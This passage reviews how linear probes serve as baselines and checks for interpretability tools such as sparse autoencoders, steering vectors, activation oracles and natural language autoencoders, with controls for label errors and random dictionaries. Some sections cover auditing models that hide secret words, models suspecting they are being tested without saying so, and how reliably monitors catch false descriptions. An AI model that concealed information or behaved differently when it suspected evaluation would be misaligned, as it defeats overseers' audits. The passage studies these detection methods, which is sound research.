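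The fair baseline for a steering vector is the difference in means, computed on the same labelled examples and with its strength tuned separately for each concept. It needs no training and detected concepts as well as the probe did on AxBench, but its steering score is low enough that a new method should be able to beat it. The probe's weights are a weak baseline because they scored only 0.098 for steering on AxBench, and even an SAE latent with an unreliable label scored higher. A researcher who has lost the labelled examples but kept the probe and the covariance of the activations can multiply the covariance by the probe's weights and use the result in place of the difference in means.

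The probe's weights are also a poor reference for judging steering vectors, since a researcher who ranks candidates by their similarity to the weights can end up preferring a worse one. The difference in means is a better reference, but Sadeghi and Becker's results on sentiment show that it isn't always the best direction either, so it can't be treated as the correct answer.

If the goal is to control the model, the new method also has to compete with prompting, which won on AxBench by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen think that comparison can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. The objection makes sense for a researcher who uses steering as a causal test of whether a direction carries the concept in its label, but it matters little to a user who just wants the model to talk about baseball. ReFT-r1 uses the same labelled examples as a probe, costs less than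 a cent per concept to train, and steered far better than the difference in means on AxBench. A new supervised steering method that beats only the difference in means has therefore not yet beaten the best cheap method that uses the same labels.

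## Can a probe grade a decoder that answers in words?

A probe can grade another method only if their outputs address the same question and can be compared. SAE latents and steering vectors meet this condition, since a latent gives each text a number, as a probe does, and a steering vector is a direction like the probe's weights. An activation decoder answers in English. A researcher can check a plain "yes" against the probe's labels, but the decoder may instead write a paragraph of claims that nobody has labelled.

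### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues make an oracle by using LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the target model, the model they want to study. To ask about a text, they run the target model on it and record the activations at one layer for one or many tokens. They write the oracle a prompt that contains the layer's number, an ordinary question mark as a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive.

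The recorded activations enter after the oracle's second layer. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues with

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The fraction scales the recorded activation $v_i$ to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the same length as $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 50 and $v_i$ has length 400, the oracle adds a vector of length 50 that points the same way as $v_i$. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer. An earlier method replaced $h_i$ instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

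Because the lengths are matched, the oracle receives only the direction of $v_i$. A probe fitted to raw activations can also use their length, so a fair comparison requires fitting the probe to activations scaled to length 1.

About 336,000 of the roughly one million training examples are yes-or-no questions, drawn equally from seven datasets on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings of the question for each task. Training takes about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B. The trained oracle accepts any question, whereas a probe answers only the one it was fitted to.

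### Yes-or-no questions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven held-out classification datasets, using 250 examples from each and three phrasings of the question per example. The oracles outperformed the untrained model, which scored near chance, and an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions. Neither the main results nor the appendices include a probe. Their main tests, on models with hidden secrets or unusual fine-tuning, also compare the oracles with other tools.

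A probe would have been easy to add. Four of the seven datasets, three on news headlines and one on the sex of historical figures, come from the study in which Kantamneni and colleagues fitted probes to 113 datasets, and Kantamneni is also a co-author of the oracle paper. The comparison needs care because the oracle sees the question and a probe doesn't. For most of the datasets, Karvonen and colleagues made the "no" examples by asking about a wrong answer half of the time, for example whether a Dutch text is in English. Each text is then equally likely to be paired with a "yes" or a "no", so a single probe that predicts "yes" or "no" from the activation alone would do no better than chance. The researcher has to fit a separate probe for each property, such as being in Dutch or being in English, and answer each question with the matching probe.

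The oracle also needs a score instead of a word if the comparison is to use AUROC. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a recipe, in a study of whether a model privately treats its situation as a test. The question is whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", and the score comes from the oracle's logits, the raw numbers it assigns to each possible next word. Language models often favour whichever option they read last, so the study asks the question in both orders and averages:

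$$s=\tfrac12\Big[(\ell_{\text{eval}}-\ell_{\text{dep}})_{\text{eval first}}+(\ell_{\text{eval}}-\ell_{\text{dep}})_{\text{dep first}}\Big].$$

Suppose the oracle leans towards "evaluation" by 0.5 and towards whichever option comes last by 1.2. The difference is then −0.7 when "evaluation" comes first and 1.7 when it comes last. The first value alone would give the answer "deployment", but the average of the two is 0.5, the original lean towards "evaluation".

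Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings of the questions moved the oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points in either direction. A probe's score doesn't depend on wording, so an oracle may trail a probe by five points only because of how the question was worded.

The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* directly compares an oracle with a dense probe. A model solved problems with and without a hint about which answer the user preferred. With the hint, it switched to that answer and wrote a justification that didn't mention the user. The task was to tell the two kinds of response apart. The oracle showed little signal at most positions in the text and reached an AUROC of 0.60 when given the whole response. The probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but that score came from the examples used to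 train it. It would probably have scored lower on new examples, so the true gap is probably smaller than 0.17 and could be close to zero.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes, in an appendix, attempts to improve oracles by training them on narrow tasks, chosen from a set of difficult problems about models' written reasoning. The narrowly trained oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly exceeded them. The paper advises others to aim for the probe's performance, which treats the probe as a practical ceiling as well as something to beat. If a full language model does no better than a weighted sum on these tasks, either the activations hold no further information or the oracles' training didn't teach them to use it. On one task, predicting when a model will backtrack, accuracy rose steeply with the number of activations the oracle received. A probe that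 reads only the last token would therefore be a weak baseline, as it was in the dispute over pooling SAE latents.

Matching a probe also means different things depending on the labels. A narrowly trained oracle uses the same labels as the probe and takes far more compute to run, so if the two tie, the probe is the better choice. If a general oracle ties with a probe on a property it wasn't trained on, it saves the researcher from labelling data for that property. It would help to report how many labelled examples a probe needs to catch up with the general oracle, since that number measures how much labelling the oracle saves.

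### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA, the test with invented biographies described in the first section, to ask for information that the input text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food, a favourite sport and a country of origin. They wrote 500 short biographies and interviews for each person and fine-tuned the target models on them. They gave a fine-tuned model a prompt containing only the person's name, passed the activations to the oracle, and asked it questions such as what the person's favourite food is. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model.

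For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without any oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the training mixtures performed within error of one another, so the broader training doesn't explain the higher score. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned the facts differently, or that the cause may be how they trained its oracle. For example, they updated all of its weights instead of adding LoRA matrices.

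Nobody knows how good 14% is, because there were too few examples of each value to train a probe to measure how much of the information was in the activations. The 500 texts per person don't help, because the test prompt contains only the name, so each person supplies one set of activations and one label per attribute. If four people like pizza, holding one out for testing leaves three positive examples for fitting the probe's thousands of weights.

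Karvonen and colleagues cite two other numbers, but neither is a ceiling. The 25% from the probes of Li and colleagues is only a lower bound, and it comes from a different dataset. The other number is the fine-tuned models' own accuracy, which is above 80% on the same kind of open question. But the models may look up a person's favourite food only after reading a question about food, in which case the activations for the name alone would never contain it. The models' knowledge was also brittle. On questions of the form "is it hockey?", their accuracy dropped to about 55%, near chance, and the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models themselves. The open-model oracles would have recovered more than half of what was available if the ceiling were 25%, but less than a fifth if it were 80%.

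A design with a thousand invented people and ten possible foods would remove some of this uncertainty, because about a hundred people would share each food, enough to fit a reasonable probe.

### Recovering the text instead of reading the model

PersonaQA grew out of a worry that decoders can answer correctly by inferring the answer themselves. An activation contains traces of the words that produced it, and a decoder might recover those words and work out the answer from them, as anyone with the original text could. Li and colleagues call this text inversion. If a film review "contains no wit, only labored gags", a decoder that recovers the phrase can tell that the review is negative, whether or not the target model had judged it so. The researcher then mistakes the decoder's conclusion for a finding about the target model.

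Oracle training may encourage this. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the forum post, says that most of the training consists of predicting words near an activation. It attributes many apparent successes to the oracle paraphrasing nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two-thirds of their classification examples because an oracle given activations for the whole text can solve many of the tasks by text inversion. The abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends building training questions that an oracle can't answer by text inversion, and questions whose answers the activations contain. A probe could help with the second recommendation by showing which answers are easy to read from the activations.

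A decoder can also ignore the activation and guess from general knowledge. In the original PersonaQA, a person's attributes fit their name, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt and like koshari. Li and colleagues ran a baseline that turns the activation back into text, then has a separate language model answer from that text. On the original dataset, the baseline's answers reflected the dataset's stereotypes. It couldn't do the task on versions with shuffled attributes or fictional ones. Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version, in which Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice, so names and general knowledge are of little use. Their 14% is low, but it is better evidence of reading activations than a much higher score on film reviews would be.

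A probe fitted to the same activations can narrow down the explanations, though it rarely settles on one:

| Probe | Decoder | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The activations contain the property in a readable form. The decoder may have read it, or rebuilt the words and worked it out |
| Right | Wrong | The decoder missed something it could have reported, or the question was badly worded |
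| Wrong | Right | The property is present in a form the probe can't read, or the decoder inferred it from the words, or it guessed well |
| Wrong | Wrong | The property may be absent, or both methods may have failed to find it |

Suppose an oracle is asked which country a writer lives in, and the text mentions only a town. A researcher could train a probe for "France" on texts about some French towns and test it on texts about others. If the probe works on the new towns, the target model probably represents the country, since the probe had no other way to learn that those towns are French. If the probe fails and the oracle still answers correctly, the oracle may have recovered the town's name and inferred the country from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the general point that probes and SAEs are simple linear operations with little capacity to add information, whereas a decoder could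 make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. But the failed probe doesn't prove that the oracle made such an inference, because the target model might represent the country nonlinearly.

### Oracles with blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) gives a clear example of the table's second row, where the probe is right and the decoder is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model knows a secret word and must not say it. For each of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), they trained cooperative copies, which give clues, and strict copies, which refuse to help. Half of the copies trained only on the game, and half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation. The researchers then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues.

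For the cooperative models trained only on the game, oracles were worst at naming the secret word when they had been trained on a model with that same word. They named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen. When a language model also gave credit for close associations, such as "tree" for "leaf", the figures were 51%, 86% and 99%. Strict models were harder for every oracle, and the differences between oracles were smaller. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse. A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to treat the word as background, because it was present in every activation the oracle saw in training and never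 helped it answer a question.

Bersia and Gaintseva do use probes as a presence check, in two places. The first set of probes reads the fine-tuned models' activations and predicts which of the five words a model hides, or that it is the original model. Their accuracy was above 98% in every condition and at every layer tested, compared with 17% for guessing, even when the model was answering arithmetic questions unrelated to the secret word. These scores are suspiciously high because the test examples came from the same fine-tuned copies as the training examples, so a probe could do well by recognising the copy instead of the word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. They also trained probes on one group of copies and tested them on others that hid the same words but had a different training mix or a different attitude to giving clues. They report that the word remained readable across many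 of these conditions. This makes it less likely that the probes were only recognising individual copies, although copies with the same word may share other traces of their training texts.

The other set of probes reads the oracle's own activations while it writes its answer. In the clue-giving condition, these probes identified the secret word about 93% of the time near the end of the network, whether or not the oracle could name it. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the information reaches the oracle and gets lost on the way to the output. The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they average over the tokens of the oracle's answer and so can pick up the words it has already written. If the oracle writes "tree" whenever the hidden word is "leaf", a probe can identify "leaf" even though the oracle never names it. According to the appendix, the recorded activations enter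 at layer 18, yet the probes did best at layer 4, with about 98% accuracy. Information can't travel from later layers to earlier ones, so the recorded activations could have affected layer 4 only through what the oracle had already written.

But the conclusion that the oracle is at fault doesn't depend on these probes. The oracle trained on the original Qwen could name the word from the same activations 94% of the time. This is better evidence than the probes that the activations contain the word, because that oracle had no labels for the secret words and couldn't have learned to recognise the fine-tuned copies. Bersia and Gaintseva also removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word most, so at least part of the problem lies in what the oracle learned.

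When an oracle doesn't report a piece of information, an auditor can't tell whether the information is absent or the oracle can't detect it. A probe can distinguish the two cases if the researcher already knows the candidate words and has labelled examples of each. But in a real audit for an unknown secret, the auditor would have no labels to train a probe on.

### Grading a description by rebuilding the activation

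Natural language autoencoders avoid labels by scoring a description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Both models, the verbalizer that writes the description and the reconstructor that reads it, start as copies of the target model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation $h$ to length 1 and measure the fraction of variance explained,

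$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.40 and the reconstructor leaves 0.12, the FVE is 0.70. Because the description consists of separate words, training can't adjust the verbalizer smoothly through them. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

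The FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, reported in the first section, does not measure whether the descriptions are true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, gives an example in which a description falsely claims that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but cite a chronicle that the passage never mentions. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check single claims.

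*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly, so a good reconstruction can come with false statements. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests a version of this claim by having a stand-in monitor model choose between the true account of a conversation's activation and a rival account. The monitor chose the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the rival was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, the monitor chose correctly only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

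Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out another weakness of reconstruction scores, which can be the same for descriptions that mean different things. Suppose one description fits activations at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ equally often, and another fits $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ equally often. The best single guess for both is $(0,0)$, with a squared error of 1, so they get the same score. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the second model learn the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of models, it kept the gains in informativeness and slowed the growth of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead reported a flat rate of false claims, perhaps because the two groups studied different models and measured false claims differently. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their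 evaluations improved early in training but that long training could worsen results on some of their auditing tests, which also suggests that doing better on the training target doesn't always make a decoder more useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions against SAE features, with which they generally found strong agreement, and against five tasks with known answers, but not against probes. A probe would have been useful on one of those tasks, classification, where the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during training. Their possible reasons include that the chosen activation doesn't contain the information and that the information is hard to put into words. If a probe on the same activations scored 87%, the description would be nearly as good as a classifier trained for the job, but if it scored 99%, the information would be present and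 the description would be leaving it out. Even then, the omission wouldn't make the description wrong, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and isn't written to answer a particular question, whereas a probe always answers the one its labels define.

Probes have a more basic limit when the claim is about the model's beliefs instead of the text. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to detect cases where Claude suspects a test without saying so. The autoencoders' explanations showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's true belief is unobservable, and that linear probes might also detect this kind of awareness. A researcher could label transcripts by whether they came from a test, but not by whether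 the model believed it was in one. A probe fitted to those labels could score well by detecting the exam-style formatting of test questions, even on transcripts where the model suspected nothing.

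## How far a probe score can be trusted without controls

A probe can get a high score that doesn't reflect what the model has learned, either because the classifier memorised the answers or because cues in the dataset predict them. When researchers use a probe to score another method, such as an SAE, a larger number of available latents can also raise the score. Controls exist for each of these problems, but few comparisons use more than one or two.

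### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. The model may have computed the parts of speech, or the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that "cat" is a noun and "ran" is a verb.

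To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang give every distinct word a random tag and keep that tag fixed in training and testing. "Cat" might always get tag 7 and "ran" tag 12. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so the model cannot have computed them, and a probe can only predict them by memorising which tag belongs to which word. The probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

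Suppose a small neural network used as a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the network and 25 for the linear probe. The network does better on the real task, but it could have got most of that score by memorising, so the linear probe gives better evidence about the model.

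Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective, and that linear probes were more selective than neural network probes of similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

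Linear probes can memorise too. A probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of 1,024 examples perfectly, including a random one. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore not useful evidence.

The control task needs adapting for most of the comparisons in this field, because they label whole texts instead of words. If every test text is new, random labels memorised in training don't help a probe, and its control accuracy will be close to chance whatever its capacity. The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs across texts, such as the last word. Even then, selectivity only tests the classifier. A probe that tells two kinds of text apart by their punctuation can be highly selective, because the punctuation does predict the label.

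### Wrong labels and giveaway cues

Kantamneni and colleagues found both kinds of dataset fault among their 113 datasets. One example is CoLA, the grammar dataset with many doubtful labels. It contains sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable English or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had a panel of language models judge the sentences again, and the panel disagreed with 25% of the labels. A single latent beat logistic regression on the sentences with those disputed labels.

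Errors on this scale can reverse a ranking. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over two classes of equal size, a perfect grammar classifier has an AUROC of only 0.75 against them. A probe that has learned the patterns in the labeling errors could score higher despite classifying grammar less accurately. The panel can also be wrong, since linguists often pick sentences for subtle violations that a language model might overlook. Even if only half of the panel's objections were right, the perfect classifier would score no more than about 0.88.

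SAE probes gained nothing on average when Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted labels on purpose, possibly because they corrupted them at random. Random mistakes have no pattern, so with enough examples they largely cancel out when a researcher fits a probe. The mistakes in a real dataset may instead follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

The other is the dataset in which texts by ChatGPT ended in a full stop more often than texts by people, so that the final token gave the answer away. The size of the leak is easy to work out for a cue that is either present or absent. If 90% of the AI texts end in a full stop and 60% of the human ones do, a classifier that looks at nothing else has an AUROC of

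$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.9 - 0.6) = 0.65.$$

A probe that reads only the last token is more likely to rely on a surface cue such as punctuation, because the activation at a full stop usually shows that the token is a full stop. Comparing the probe with an SAE doesn't expose the problem, because both can score well by using the cue. A classifier given only the final token would expose it. A classifier given only word counts can similarly expose cues in vocabulary, and on AxBench one reached 0.914.

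### Dictionaries with random parts

A probe that scores an SAE takes its inputs from the SAE, so a high score may reflect what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by training SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values. If the usual scores reflect learned features, these SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones.

The paper uses three versions:

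- In the frozen decoder, every latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move a little but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that detect are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. For the probing test, they chose latents as Kantamneni and colleagues did and fitted a linear probe to them. The concepts were professions, product types and sentiment, languages, programming languages, and news topics. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracies with five latents for BatchTopK, an SAE design that keeps only the strongest latents across a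 batch of tokens, here about 160 per token. Where the researchers tried two ways of drawing the random weights, the table gives the better result.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.849 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.779 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.731 | 0.812 | 0.798 |

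The closest result is on Llama, where the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.848 and the trained one 0.874. Scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between training runs, so this gap is within that range. The gaps are wider on Gemma. The abstract's claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong for probing, since with one latent the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons.

The paper also doesn't interpret these results carefully enough. A probe reads the values of the latents, which the encoder computes. The encoder was trained in both frozen-decoder versions, so the 0.848 score doesn't show how well random detectors work. The frozen-encoder version does test them, and it scores 0.08 to 0.12 below the trained SAE. It still achieves between two thirds and four fifths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for detectors that learned only a threshold.

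A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Take an activation with 2,304 entries, as in Gemma-2-2B, with equal noise in all directions, and let the concept move the activation by 8 standard deviations. A dense probe would make almost no mistakes. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$ with the concept, so along that direction the two classes are only 0.17 standard deviations apart and the best cut-off is right 53% of the time. But the researcher may choose among 73,728 random directions. The best of them has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which separates the classes by 0.72 standard deviations and gives an accuracy of

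$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.72}{2}\right)\approx 0.64.$$

Combining the best five candidates gives about 0.77, even though nothing in this dictionary represents the concept. The concept is strong and there are many candidates, so some correlate with it by chance.

A probe score therefore depends partly on how strongly the activations contain the concept and how many latents the researcher could choose from, neither of which shows whether the SAE isolated the concept in its own latent. The margin over a random encoder of the same size comes closer to measuring that. For the Llama SAE, that margin is 0.076, much less impressive than 0.874.

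Other standard scores had the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of latents and then used them to predict where each latent is active, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Partly random SAEs also nearly matched trained ones on causal editing, in a test that swaps latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks that the country changes while other facts do not. At Gemma's layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.728 and the trained one 0.720. At the other two layers, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5, and the results at those two layers hardly distinguish one SAE from another.

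### A test in which the right features are known

Because the true features of real activations are unknown, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also builds artificial activations from known features. It draws 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and makes each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs have exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, a closer match to the data than anyone could choose for a real model. For each true feature, the researchers find the latent with the highest cosine similarity.

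When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for every token, recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, as seems to be true in language models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

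So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. How far this applies to real SAEs is less clear. The researchers argue that a more realistic test, with correlated features, would be harder. But their test is harder than reality in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 160 active latents they allowed in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. TopK's success also did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions came close to the trained one, as with the other designs.

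### Similar scores from different features

If an SAE's latents are features of the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find most of them again. To test this, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

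For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents in common with the reference SAE rose from 2.2% at 5 million training tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. The probe scores show no such trend. With 16,000 latents and about 80 active, a probe on the single best latent had an accuracy of 0.732 at 5 million tokens, 0.787 at 25 million, 0.729 at 50 million and 0.765 for the reference. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored higher than the reference in three of the four BatchTopK settings on this model. Someone choosing between these two SAEs by probe score would often pick the one trained on a hundredth of the data, and could not tell from the scores that the two share few latents.

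Partial matches can also mislead. The two pairings agreed on a partner for 67% of latents even at 5 million tokens, but a latent and its agreed partner may represent different things. In another SAE design, for example, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Only closely aligned pairs, such as two latents for comparative adjectives, had the same meaning.

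Ghosh and colleagues did not train a second reference SAE on the full data, so it isn't known how many latents even two well-trained SAEs would share. Earlier work on Llama-3-8B found only about 30% in common between runs that differed in their random starting weights, which suggests that the highest achievable overlap may be far below 100%. But independent runs might also share fewer latents than the reported percentages suggest, because both SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs listed, the partners have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents.

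A latent can get a good probe score even if a second SAE training run produces no such latent. This matters when a researcher uses the score to support a claim about that latent, for example that the model has a feature for deception. It matters little to someone who only wants a detector, since either SAE will do.

### One direction with most of the variance

Some activations contain a few entries that are hundreds of times larger than the rest, typically at the first token of a text. These massive activations dominate any measure based on variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that, in the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component, the single direction along which the activations vary most.

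An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets an excellent score, whatever it does with the rest. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 96.85% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.9685$), so the total variance is about 32 times the variance outside that direction. An SAE that leaves 0.44% of the total variance unexplained therefore leaves 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the most extreme case, the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

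The direction also affects which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. They attribute this to many different sets of latents being able to add up to the same large direction, so that each training run learns its own set. In the models with this problem, removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 that recurred in another run from 4–40% to 73–99.5%.

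Since so much of the variance lies in one direction, a probe might get its score from there too. Delisle and Tan checked this on four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews and of Amazon reviews, the topic of news stories, and the emotion in short messages. They averaged each input over the first 64 tokens and fitted logistic regression. These are the average accuracies over the four tasks, as a range over eight models:

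| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The dominant direction alone | 38–40% |
| 20 SAE latents picked at random | 46–48% |
| The 20 latents most informative about the label | 74–81% |
| The full activation | 79–86% |

The tasks have two, two, four and six classes, so random guessing would be right about 35% of the time on average, and always choosing the most common class would do slightly better. The dominant direction therefore carries almost no information about these labels. Removing it from the full activation changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the problem that distorts the variance figures barely affects the probe scores.

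A probe score can also miss a large change in the dictionary. Removing the direction before training changed the average accuracy of the 20-latent probes by less than one percentage point in every model. But Delisle and Tan also tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 top-ranked latents. For Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the ordinary SAE, and it worked 37.5% of the time with the corrected one. The probe score missed this difference because the probe picks latents by how well they predict a label, and the troublesome latents are only about 1% of the dictionary.

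This study draws random latents from a fully trained SAE, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses random dictionaries. Choosing the trained latents by their labels instead raises the score from under 50% to 74% or more, and the frozen encoder shows how much label-based selection can raise the score when the latents themselves are random. A comparison that included both controls could separate the effect of training on an SAE's probe score from the effect of selection, which neither study can do alone.

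### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples, with a separate set for choosing latents, layers and settings | The method fitted accidents of its sample, or won because the researcher tried many versions |
| A control task with random labels tied to something that recurs | The classifier memorised its answers |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the model | The score comes from the input and the network's layout, and training added nothing |
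| A classifier on word counts, text length or the final token | The texts give the label away on the surface |
| Test texts with a known cue removed or reversed | The method depends on that cue |
| A second opinion on a sample of the labels | A method looks good because it copies labelling mistakes, or bad because it doesn't |
| An equally large dictionary with a random encoder, and the same procedure for choosing latents | The score comes from the number of candidates |
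| Randomly picked latents from the trained SAE | Any handful of latents would do as well |
| The dominant direction alone, and the activation without it | One very large direction produces the score |
| Several training runs, with latents matched between them | A claim about one latent rests on an accident of one run |

The controls a study needs depend on its claim. If it compares a probe with a new method, the surface classifier and the label check matter most, because a flaw in the data can favor either one. If it uses a probe to score an SAE, the random encoder is essential. If it uses a probe to check whether information is present in a model's activations, it needs the untrained model and the control task to show that the information is there and that the probe didn't supply it.

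Most of the controls take minutes because a linear probe is quick to fit. The exception is the frozen SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so training all three versions alongside a new SAE quadruples the GPU time. A researcher who only needs a probing test can probably skip this training. The probe never uses the decoder, so it should be enough to draw random encoder directions and set their thresholds so that as many latents are active as in the trained SAE.

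## What happens when the probe and the judged method share assumptions

A control such as a random dictionary shows whether chance could have produced a score, but not whether the probe and the method it is used to judge make the same errors. That depends on how much the two have in common.

| Method | What it shares with a probe | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | It reads one weighted sum of the activation, usually at the same layer. Researchers name or score it with the same concepts and labelled texts. | The SAE learns its directions from unlabelled text, and each latent has a threshold. |
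| Difference in means | It is a single direction at one layer, computed from the same labelled examples. | As a steering vector, it has to change what the model writes. |
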